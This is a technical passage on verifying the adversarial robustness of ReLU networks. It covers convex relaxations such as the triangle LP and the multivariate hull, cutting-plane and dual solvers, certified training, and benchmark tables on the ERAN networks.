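5. **Compare with the optimum of the triangle LP on the same intervals.** If the LP does noticeably better, the slopes haven't converged, or the intervals contain information that a plain backward pass can't use. If the two agree and the bound is still negative, more optimisation on these intervals is pointless.

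If LP-ALL also returns a negative number, the verifier needs a method outside LP-ALL's family, such as splitting, a constraint on several neurons, or the negated property that Ehlers adds. The LP is too slow to run on every query, but running it on a few typical failures is usually enough to choose a remedy.

The remaining error comes from a different source in each of the three queries. The table starts from a verifier that computes its intervals with interval arithmetic and uses CROWN's slopes of 0 or 1 for the margin.

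| Query | Best attack | Starting bound | After refining intervals | After optimising slopes | Triangle LP | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | -0.5 | -0.5 | -0.5 | -0.5 | Box domain |
| B | 0.2 | -0.8 | -0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | Slopes |
| C | 1.1 | -0.15 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Intervals |

The error of 1 that remains in query C has the same origin as the error in query A.

Verifying a whole test set takes less time if the more demanding methods run only on the images that the quicker ones leave undecided. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, use interval arithmetic first, then a mixture of interval arithmetic and CROWN, and then full CROWN. They run α,β-CROWN only on selected networks. Cutting α,β-CROWN's time limit on CIFAR-10 from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image left their comparison of training methods unchanged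 and reduced the verification time for one method from 1,311 to 208 hours. More time is therefore often a poor way to settle a query that is still undecided after 100 seconds.

### Changing the network instead

A verifier's user may be able to replace the network with one that computes the same function but is easier to bound, though this can't always make the bounds exact, even for simple functions. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* proves that no finite ReLU network that computes the maximum of two inputs has exact triangle bounds on every input box. The proof chooses a point where the two inputs are equal and a box around it so small that every ReLU either never switches there or switches exactly where the inputs are equal. On this box, the network's triangle bounds are no tighter than those of x2 + max(0, x1 - x2), which uses a single ReLU. With the box rescaled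 to [0, 1] in each input, this is the rewritten MaxPool neuron from earlier, whose upper bound was 1.5 instead of 1. Convex piecewise linear functions of one input don't have this problem, because each can be computed by some network with exact triangle bounds. Query A contains a maximum of two inputs, since a1 + a2 equals x1 plus the larger of abs(x1) and abs(x2).

The theorem rules out exact bounds, but close bounds are still possible. The same paper cites an earlier result that, for any continuous function on a bounded region and any tolerance, some ReLU network has interval bounds within that tolerance of the function's true range. So even interval bounds, the loosest method, can work well on a suitable network, although that network may be very large.

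A serious objection to worrying about the relaxation gap is that anyone who trains the network can choose weights for which the bound is good, as the LPD networks in the 2019 study illustrate. Salman and colleagues accept this point and write that the barrier need not be a problem if the goal is a training method that lowers the certified error.

Training can shrink the gap by including the verifier's bound in the training objective. The usual method, certified training, replaces each class score or margin with its worst certified value and minimises the loss. That loss is an upper bound on the true worst-case loss, so it includes the relaxation's error, and gradient descent reduces the error along with the rest. It can do this by making neurons stable. If the first example neuron computed x1 + x2 + b, its interval would be [b - 2, b + 2] and its triangle's largest error would be 1 - b²/4.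 This is 1 at b = 0, 0.75 at b = 1 and 0 at b = 2. But at b = 2 the neuron is active for every allowed input, so it no longer adds a bend to the function, and a network with too few bends classifies badly.

### Why looser bounds train better

Interval arithmetic is often better to train on than the tightest relaxation, even though the tightest relaxation forces the fewest neurons to become stable. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same MNIST network with several relaxations and measured the share of images they could certify at ε = 0.3. The tightness score in the table comes from a separate, ordinarily trained network. It is the area under the curve of certified images against radius, so a higher score means a tighter relaxation.

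| Relaxation used in training | Tightness | Certified images |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox (exact linear layers, flat lines at unstable ReLUs) | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| Interval arithmetic for hidden layers, CROWN for the output | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| DeepZ, Fast-Lin | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN, DeepPoly | 3.36 | 70.2% |

Good networks for the tighter relaxations do exist. hBox always gives bounds at least as good as interval arithmetic, so it certifies every image that interval arithmetic certifies on the same network. With a perfect optimiser, training on hBox would therefore do at least as well as training on interval arithmetic. It did 3 points worse because gradient descent failed to find equally good weights.

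Jovanović and colleagues trace this to the training loss, which some relaxations make discontinuous and some make so sensitive to the weights that it becomes strongly nonlinear. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (Balauca, Müller and colleagues, 2024) shows the discontinuity in a network with one neuron, max(0, x + w) + 1, where x lies in [-1, 1] and w is the trained weight. For w between -1 and 1 the true minimum is 1, and interval arithmetic finds it. CROWN's rule switches the lower slope from 0 to 1 as w rises past zero, so its lower bound is 1 at w = -0.01 but only 0.01 at w = 0.01. The gradient at w = 0.01 does not reflect the nearby jump.

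They remove such jumps by averaging the loss over small random changes to the weights. In one of their plots, changes with a standard deviation of 0.000001 left a bad local minimum in place, 0.00005 removed it, and 0.0005 flattened the loss almost completely. In their main illustration, interval training with ordinary gradients certified 91.23% of images and DeepPoly training 90.04%. With smoothing, DeepPoly rose to 91.88% and interval training fell to 90.46%. This supports the explanation that optimisation is the obstacle, but the tighter bounds gained only 0.65 points over the best interval result.

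### Evidence from 2026

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes interval arithmetic as central to all recent leading methods of certified training, but the best of these methods no longer train on the interval bound alone. MTL-IBP, for example, minimises a weighted average of the interval loss and the loss at an adversarial example found by PGD. SABR applies interval arithmetic to a smaller box around such an example. Neither loss is guaranteed to be an upper bound on the worst-case loss, so a verifier that splits neurons has to prove robustness after training. The state of the art therefore depends on both training networks to be verifiable and verifying them with more than a single relaxed bound.

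De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, reports that networks with the best certificates still have a worse balance of accuracy and robustness than networks trained against attacks, but verifiers still can't certify the attack-trained networks in reasonable time. De Palma therefore trains a certifiable network to match the internal features of an attack-trained one. This improved the balance for several existing training methods, and the resulting networks were much easier to certify than the attack-trained ones.

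Kaulen and colleagues compared four training methods, tuning each for a range of trade-offs between accuracy and certified robustness. On CIFAR-10 at the small radius of 2/255, the newer methods, SABR and MTL-IBP, were clearly ahead. At 8/255, the four methods performed similarly overall, and plain interval training was still among the best when accuracy on unaltered images mattered more. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at larger radii has stalled. They also found that tuning on the test images, a common practice in this field, gave better results in every case than tuning on separate images, so published figures are probably too optimistic.

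The objection therefore holds only in part. People who train their own network can make the gap small, but the network becomes less accurate, especially at large radii. People who verify a network already in use can't change its weights, so their gap is as large as the measurements on ordinary and adversarially trained networks suggest. Mao and colleagues point out that certified training has so far used only single-neuron relaxations. They suggest that relaxing several neurons together might work better, because every continuous piecewise linear function can then be represented by some network whose bounds are exact.

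## Tightening a single neuron beyond the triangle

Even when a network's weights are fixed, the relaxation can be tightened. The triangle is the tightest convex relaxation only in the two variables z and a. A relaxation that keeps the neuron's inputs as separate variables can be tighter, even if it still treats one neuron at a time.

In the example network, z1 = x1 + x2 equals 1 at both (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5), so the triangle allows a1 to reach 1.5 at both points. The value 1.5 comes from an average that puts weight 1/4 on z1 = -2, which occurs only at the input (-1, -1). Since x1 can't exceed 1, inputs that average to (1, 0) must all lie on the edge x1 = 1, which rules out (-1, -1). On that edge z1 is never negative, so a1 = z1 and the average output is exactly 1.

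The multivariate hull of a neuron is the smallest convex set containing every possible combination of its inputs and output. For the first neuron, the hull's upper bounds on a1 are x1 + 1 and x2 + 1. The triangle's upper edge, (x1 + x2 + 2)/2, is the average of these two bounds, so the smaller bound is never above it.

| Input (x1, x2) | True a1 | Largest a1 in the triangle | Largest a1 in the multivariate hull |
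|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| (1, -1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The hull is exact at every corner of the input box, because a corner is not an average of other points in the box. The triangle can be very loose there. Suppose a neuron sums 100 inputs, each between -1 and 1. If half of them are 1 and the other half are -1, then z = 0. The triangle allows outputs up to 50, while the hull allows only the true value, 0. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* proves that this difference can grow in proportion to the number of inputs.

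### The inequalities over a box

Anderson and colleagues described this hull using the integer program's binary variable δ. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* gives the inequalities without δ, much as eliminating δ from the big-M encoding gives the triangle.

Let z = w·x + b, with each input x_i in its own interval. Let t_i be the position of x_i within that interval, from 0 at the end where w_i·x_i is smallest to 1 at the end where it is largest. Let c_i be the amount by which z rises as t_i goes from 0 to 1. Then

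z = l + c_1·t_1 + ... + c_n·t_n,

where l is the smallest pre-activation over the box. The largest is u = l + c_1 + ... + c_n.

Now choose a weight v_i between 0 and 1 for each input so that v_1·c_1 + ... + v_n·c_n = u. Every such choice gives a valid upper limit on the output:

a ≤ v_1·c_1·t_1 + ... + v_n·c_n·t_n.

The right side is never negative, so the limit holds when the neuron is inactive. When the neuron is active, a = z, and subtracting the right side from z gives l plus the sum of (1 - v_i)·c_i·t_i. Each t_i is at most 1, so this difference is at most l + (u - l) - u = 0, and the limit holds.

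The triangle's upper edge gives every input the same weight, u/(u - l). To get the lowest limit at a particular input x, a verifier should put as much weight as possible on the inputs with the smallest t_i. It gives them weight 1, in increasing order of t_i, until the total of their c_i would exceed u. The next input gets whatever fraction is needed to reach u, and the rest get 0. Each limit found this way has the form

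a ≤ (sum of c_i·t_i over a set I) + r·t_h,

where I contains the inputs with weight 1, h is the input with the fractional weight, and r is u minus the sum of c_i over I. The number r is also the pre-activation when the inputs in I are at their low ends and all the others are at their high ends. Together with a ≥ 0, a ≥ z and the limits on the inputs, these inequalities describe the multivariate hull exactly.

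To see that no smaller convex set is possible, fix a point x in the box and draw a number τ uniformly at random between 0 and 1. Set each input i to its high end if t_i is at least τ, and to its low end otherwise. This gives a random corner of the box whose average is x, because input i is high with probability t_i. As τ rises from 0 to 1, the inputs drop to their low ends in increasing order of t_i, and z falls from u until it becomes negative when input h drops. Before that, the neuron's output is r plus the c_i of the inputs in I that are still high, and afterwards it is 0. Each of these c_i is included with probability t_i, and r with probability t_h, so the average output is exactly the limit above. The point that pairs x with this output is an average of points on the neuron's graph, so every convex set that contains the graph must contain it.

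The paper gives two proofs. One uses the same corners and a result about submodular functions, which have diminishing returns. The other eliminates δ and takes a dual, which turns the choice of weights into a fractional knapsack problem, where items may be divided.

### Many inequalities, but a quick search

Each inequality corresponds to an edge of the box that crosses from z ≥ 0 to z < 0. Along that edge, the inputs in I stay at their low ends while input h moves from its high end to its low end. A box in n dimensions has n·2^(n-1) edges. The number that cross, and so the number of inequalities, is at least n and can be as high as ⌈n/2⌉ times the number of ways to choose ⌈n/2⌉ items from n. This maximum is 2 for two inputs, 1,260 for ten and about 5 × 10^30 for a hundred.

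The family has too many inequalities for a solver to list, so the verifier checks each candidate solution against the lowest limit at that point. It finds this limit by sorting the neuron's inputs by t_i and applying the greedy rule. If the candidate's output is within the limit, it satisfies the whole family. Otherwise, the inequality that sets the limit is the most violated one. Sorting takes time proportional to n·log n, and a method based on weighted medians takes time proportional to n.

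For the first neuron, c_1 = c_2 = 2 and u = 2. At (1, 0), the positions are t_1 = 1 and t_2 = 1/2, so input 2 comes first and uses up the total of 2. This gives a1 ≤ 2·t_2 = x2 + 1, which is 1 at this point, 0.5 below the triangle LP's value of 1.5.

A cutting-plane method can use these searches to solve the triangle LP, add the most violated inequality at each neuron, and solve the LP again. Because the search is fast, the LP with all the hull's inequalities can in theory be solved in polynomial time.

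### Queries A and C

For the second neuron, with z2 = x1 - x2, the hull's upper limits are a2 ≤ x1 + 1 and a2 ≤ 1 - x2. Adding a2 ≤ 1 - x2 to a1 ≤ x2 + 1 cancels x2 and gives a1 + a2 ≤ 2. The margin of query A, 2.5 - a1 - a2, is therefore at least 0.5, which is the exact minimum, whereas the triangle LP gave -0.5.

The number of rounds the cutting-plane method needs depends on which optimal point the solver returns. If it returns (1, 0) with a1 = a2 = 1.5, both neurons violate an inequality, and one round proves the property. A solver that moves from corner to corner might return (1, 1) with a1 = 2 and a2 = 1, where only the second neuron violates an inequality. Adding a2 ≤ 1 - x2 then moves the optimum to (1, -1), where the bound is still -0.5. A second round adds a1 ≤ x2 + 1 and raises the bound to 0.5.

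Query C improves as well. The hulls of the first two neurons give z4 = a1 + a2 - 1 ≤ 1, so the interval for z4 is [-1, 1]. Finding this interval earlier took an integer program. With it, the triangle program returns the exact minimum, 1.1.

But the fourth neuron also shows that the hull should not replace the triangle. Its inputs a1 and a2 each lie in [0, 2], and the hull over that box gives a4 ≤ a1 + a2/2 and a4 ≤ a1/2 + a2. At a1 = a2 = 1, both limits are 1.5, while the triangle over [-1, 1] allows only 1. The hull is looser there because it covers the whole box, including a1 = a2 = 2, which the earlier constraints rule out. With the hull alone, the bound on query C would be 0.6 instead of 1.1.

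*Scaling the Convex Barrier with Sparse Dual Algorithms* (De Palma, Behl and colleagues, 2021) shows that the original formulation can give a worse bound than the triangle LP because it doesn't explicitly include the pre-activation interval. The paper keeps the big-M constraints alongside the new ones, so the combined relaxation is never looser than the triangle.

### Why this passes the barrier

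LP-ALL is optimal only among methods that use convex sets in z and a. The multivariate hull also encloses each ReLU separately, but in the space of its output and all its inputs, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. In query A, the gain comes from x2, which appears with opposite signs in the limits for the two neurons. The triangles' upper edges also contain x2 with opposite signs, but they combine it with x1 in a fixed proportion, so the sum of the two edges still rises with x1.

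Some error remains because the hull still treats each neuron separately. Suppose the margin is 1.5 - a1 - a2 + x1. Its exact minimum is 0.5, because a1 + a2 - x1 is the larger of abs(x1) and abs(x2). But at the origin the hulls allow a1 = a2 = 1, so their bound is -0.5, the same as the triangle LP's. The first neuron's output of 1 is an average over the corners (1, 1) and (-1, -1), and the second's is an average over (1, -1) and (-1, 1). No single average over the corners gives both outputs. Adding a constraint on the two neurons together, a1 + a2 ≤ x1 + 1, gives the exact minimum. In deeper layers, the hull also treats a neuron's inputs as independent, so the box domain still causes error, but one layer further back.

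The convex hull needs more constraints than the triangle, and each can involve every input of the neuron, whereas the triangle's upper edge involves only z and a. An alternative formulation avoids the long list of inequalities by giving each neuron its own copies of all its inputs, but for two fully connected layers of 1,000 neurons, that adds about a million variables.

Verifiers can also use a relaxation between the triangle and the full hull. In *Partition-Based Formulations for Mixed-Integer Optimization of Trained ReLU Neural Networks*, Tsay, Thebelt and colleagues (2021) divide a neuron's inputs into groups and treat each group's weighted sum as one variable. One group per input gives the full hull, and a single group gives the triangle. Using a few groups keeps the relaxation small while making it tighter than the triangle. They report that such formulations outperform existing ones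 when a solver optimises over a trained network.

### Tests on the ERAN networks

*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* turns the inequalities into two verifiers. OptC2V uses the cutting-plane method, with three rounds of new inequalities for every bound it computes. FastC2V runs an ordinary backward pass with DeepPoly's lines, then a forward pass to recover the values of all neurons at the relaxed optimum. It replaces the upper line of each neuron that violates a hull inequality, runs the backward pass again, and keeps the better of the two bounds.

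On query A, the first backward pass gives 0.5 - x1, whose minimum is -0.5, at x1 = 1. This expression doesn't depend on x2, and FastC2V sets such inputs to the middle of their range, which here is 0. At (1, 0), both neurons violate an inequality, and the second pass gives 2.5 - (x2 + 1) - (1 - x2) = 0.5. If FastC2V had chosen x2 = 1, it would have replaced only the second neuron's line, and the bound would have stayed at -0.5.

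The experiments used seven networks from the public ERAN collection, six that classify handwritten digits and one that classifies CIFAR-10 photographs. Each network was tested on the first 1,000 test images, excluding those it misclassified. The perturbation sizes, from 2/255 to 0.3, came from earlier work that described them as challenging. The "triangle LP" column is essentially LP-ALL, since the method solves a linear program for every neuron whose sign can't be determined by interval arithmetic. Each entry gives the number of images verified and the average number of seconds per image. The last column counts the images on which a gradient attack found no adversarial example, so no verifier can exceed that count.

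| Network | DeepPoly | FastC2V | Triangle LP | OptC2V | Attack failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 6 layers of 100 | 160 (0.7) | 279 (8.7) | 201 (50.5) | 429 (136.7) | 842 |
| Digits, 9 layers of 100 | 182 (1.4) | 269 (19.3) | 223 (385.6) | 384 (759.4) | 820 |
| Digits, 6 layers of 200 | 292 (2.4) | 477 (25.2) | 344 (218.2) | 601 (402.8) | 901 |
| Digits, 9 layers of 200 | 259 (5.6) | 392 (57.2) | 307 (2,824.7) | 528 (3,450.7) | 911 |
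| Digits, small convolutional | 162 (0.9) | 274 (5.3) | 242 (23.1) | 436 (55.4) | 746 |
| Digits, large convolutional | 652 (7.4) | 691 (16.3) | 743 (24.9) | 771 (102.0) | 831 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | 359 (2.8) | 390 (15.3) | 373 (38.1) | 398 (104.8) | 482 |

OptC2V verified more images than the triangle LP on every network, and more than twice as many on the smallest one. Across all seven networks, it verified 64% of the images that the attack failed on, and the triangle LP verified 44%. It took 1.2 to 4.1 times as long as the triangle LP. (The paper's text puts the upper end at 2.7, which is too low for the large convolutional network.)

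FastC2V verified more images than the triangle LP on six of the seven networks and was between 1.5 and 49 times faster. This is direct evidence that it passes the barrier, because no backward pass that uses only the triangle's lines can beat LP-ALL. On the seventh, the large convolutional network, the triangle LP verified 52 more images. That network had gone through certified training, which usually shrinks the triangle's gap, so the new inequalities probably had less room to tighten the bounds.

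FastC2V uses only one upper line per neuron, and a hull inequality can be looser than the triangle's edge elsewhere in the box. For example, a1 ≤ x2 + 1 allows a1 = 2 at (-1, 1), where the triangle allows at most 1 and the true value is 0. This may be why repeating the procedure gave no further improvement in the experiments.

The test also compared OptC2V with kPoly, Singh and colleagues' verifier that relaxes several neurons together. OptC2V verified more images on five networks, and kPoly verified more on the other two, by 12 images and by 1. The two methods use different information, so a verifier could combine them.

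Very small weights made the linear programs for the three convolutional networks numerically unstable, so the implementation treated weights and bounds smaller than 0.00001 as zero. Strictly, the triangle LP and OptC2V results for these networks therefore apply to slightly altered versions of them. FastC2V doesn't have this problem.

### A dual solver for the hull

OptC2V can take almost an hour per image on the largest fully connected network. De Palma and colleagues moved the computation to a GPU by working with the dual, in which each inequality has a multiplier. The bound stays valid even if the solver stores only a few multipliers and leaves the rest at zero.

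Their Active Set solver first improves the multipliers of the big-M constraints, which give the triangle's bound. Every few hundred steps, it finds the variable values that minimise the dual expression for the current multipliers. These values have a closed form because each variable outside the input layer goes to one end of its range. At these values, the solver uses the greedy search to find the most violated inequality for each neuron and adds its multiplier to the active set. In their tests of bound quality, the solver added at most seven inequalities per neuron. Each inequality uses only some of the neuron's weights, so every step takes longer than an ordinary pass, and convolutional layers need specially written code.

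A first experiment compared the Active Set solver with Gurobi, which added one hull inequality per neuron. After 600 steps, Active Set gave better bounds on average in about a twentieth of Gurobi's time. The experiment measures only tightness because it computed upper bounds on the margin, which can prove that an adversarial example exists but not that a network is robust.

The next experiment ran the solvers inside branch and bound, with the usual limit of one hour per property. It used 100 true properties on each of three CIFAR-10 networks with 3,172 to 6,756 ReLUs. The perturbation sizes had been tuned earlier to make verification difficult, which favours tighter relaxations. The table gives the average time and the share of properties that timed out. In the rows marked "mixed", the verifier uses the triangle's dual on easy subproblems and switches to Active Set only where it estimates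 that the better bound will save more time than it takes to compute.

| Bounding method | Base network | Wide network | Deep network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual of the triangle relaxation | 827 s, 19% | 534 s, 12% | 253 s, 4% |
| Active Set, 100 steps | 422 s, 7% | 170 s, 3% | 227 s, 2% |
| Mixed, 600 steps | 360 s, 6% | 181 s, 3% | 148 s, 1% |
| Mixed, 1,650 steps | 463 s, 6% | 286 s, 3% | 251 s, 1% |
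| Gurobi, triangle LP plus one inequality per neuron | 949 s, 15% | 762 s, 6% | 800 s, 2% |

The better bounds reduced the average number of subproblems from 68,582 to 9,472 on the base network and from 35,877 to 1,873 on the wide one. This saved more time than the slower steps added. But running 1,650 steps took longer overall than running 600 on every network, so the tightest bound was not the best choice. Gurobi needed the fewest subproblems of the methods in the table on all three networks but was still the slowest.

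Active Set uses more memory as it adds inequalities. A second solver, Saddle Point, can use the whole family of inequalities with a fixed amount of memory because it stores only a few running totals for each neuron. However, it limits the size of the multipliers, which can weaken the bound. Saddle Point was competitive on the base network but clearly slower on the other two.

### What current verifiers use

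Unlike the triangle, the multivariate hull hasn't become standard in the leading tools. In Ladner and colleagues' report on the 2026 competition, the team behind the winner, α,β-CROWN, lists cutting planes among its techniques but doesn't mention the hull, though other tools may use it. One likely reason for the hull's limited use is that backward passes with split constraints became so fast that a verifier often has time to split more neurons instead.

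α,β-CROWN uses a different kind of cutting plane. Its earlier cuts came from an integer-programming solver, which was too slow for large networks. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) introduces BICCOS, which instead learns cuts from the branch-and-bound search. When the verifier has proved that no violation occurs for some combination of active and inactive neurons, BICCOS adds an inequality that excludes this combination from every other subproblem. *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes this inequality, which requires the sum of δ over the combination's active neurons, minus the sum over its inactive ones, to be at most the number of active neurons minus 1. The verifier Marabou uses similar cuts.

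In Query A, one such cut completes the proof. When both neurons are active, a1 + a2 = 2·x1 ≤ 2, so the property holds and the verifier can exclude that case with the cut δ1 + δ2 ≤ 1. The big-M encoding contains a1 ≤ 2δ1 and a2 ≤ 2δ2. Adding these and applying the cut gives a1 + a2 ≤ 2(δ1 + δ2) ≤ 2, which proves the other three cases at once. Unlike a hull inequality, the cut excludes some real inputs, such as (1, 0), but only ones that the verifier has already shown to be safe.

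### Other ways past the triangle

Constraints on several neurons together remove some of the errors that the multivariate hull leaves, but not all, as the earlier example from Mao and colleagues shows. They prove that such constraints can settle every query if the verifier also rewrites the network in an equivalent form or divides the problem into convex pieces.

Semidefinite relaxations start from a different description of the ReLU: a ≥ 0, a ≥ z and a(a - z) = 0. They replace the products of variables in the last equation with new variables that must satisfy a joint constraint. Azuma, Kim and Yamashita (2026) prove in *Order-2 Tightness of Block-Sparse SOS Relaxations for One-Layer ReLU Network Verification* that one relaxation of this type is exact for certain networks with one hidden layer. The theorem requires that each unstable neuron share inputs with at most one other, and that both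 depend on the shared inputs through the same weighted sum, up to scaling. It also places conditions on the intervals and the objective. The neurons in query A share both inputs but combine them as x1 + x2 and x1 - x2, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

| Method | Assumption it drops | How it works | Recent result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting a neuron's cases | One convex set covers the neuron's whole interval | The verifier bounds the active and inactive cases separately. | With splitting, the method of Chiu and colleagues verified 27 to 63.5 percentage points more images than earlier methods. |
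| Constraints over several neurons | Each ReLU has its own separate set | Inequalities limit combinations of outputs, such as a1 + a2. | Shmuel and Katz also tried constraining nearly all neurons. This solved only 94 of 344 queries because it took too long, while constraining a few selected neurons solved 301. |
| Semidefinite constraints | All constraints are linear in the network's values | The relaxation also constrains products of variables, which links neurons to each other. | Azuma and colleagues proved exactness for some one-layer networks. *SDP-CROWN* adds one parameter per layer to a backward pass and handles networks with up to 65,000 neurons. |
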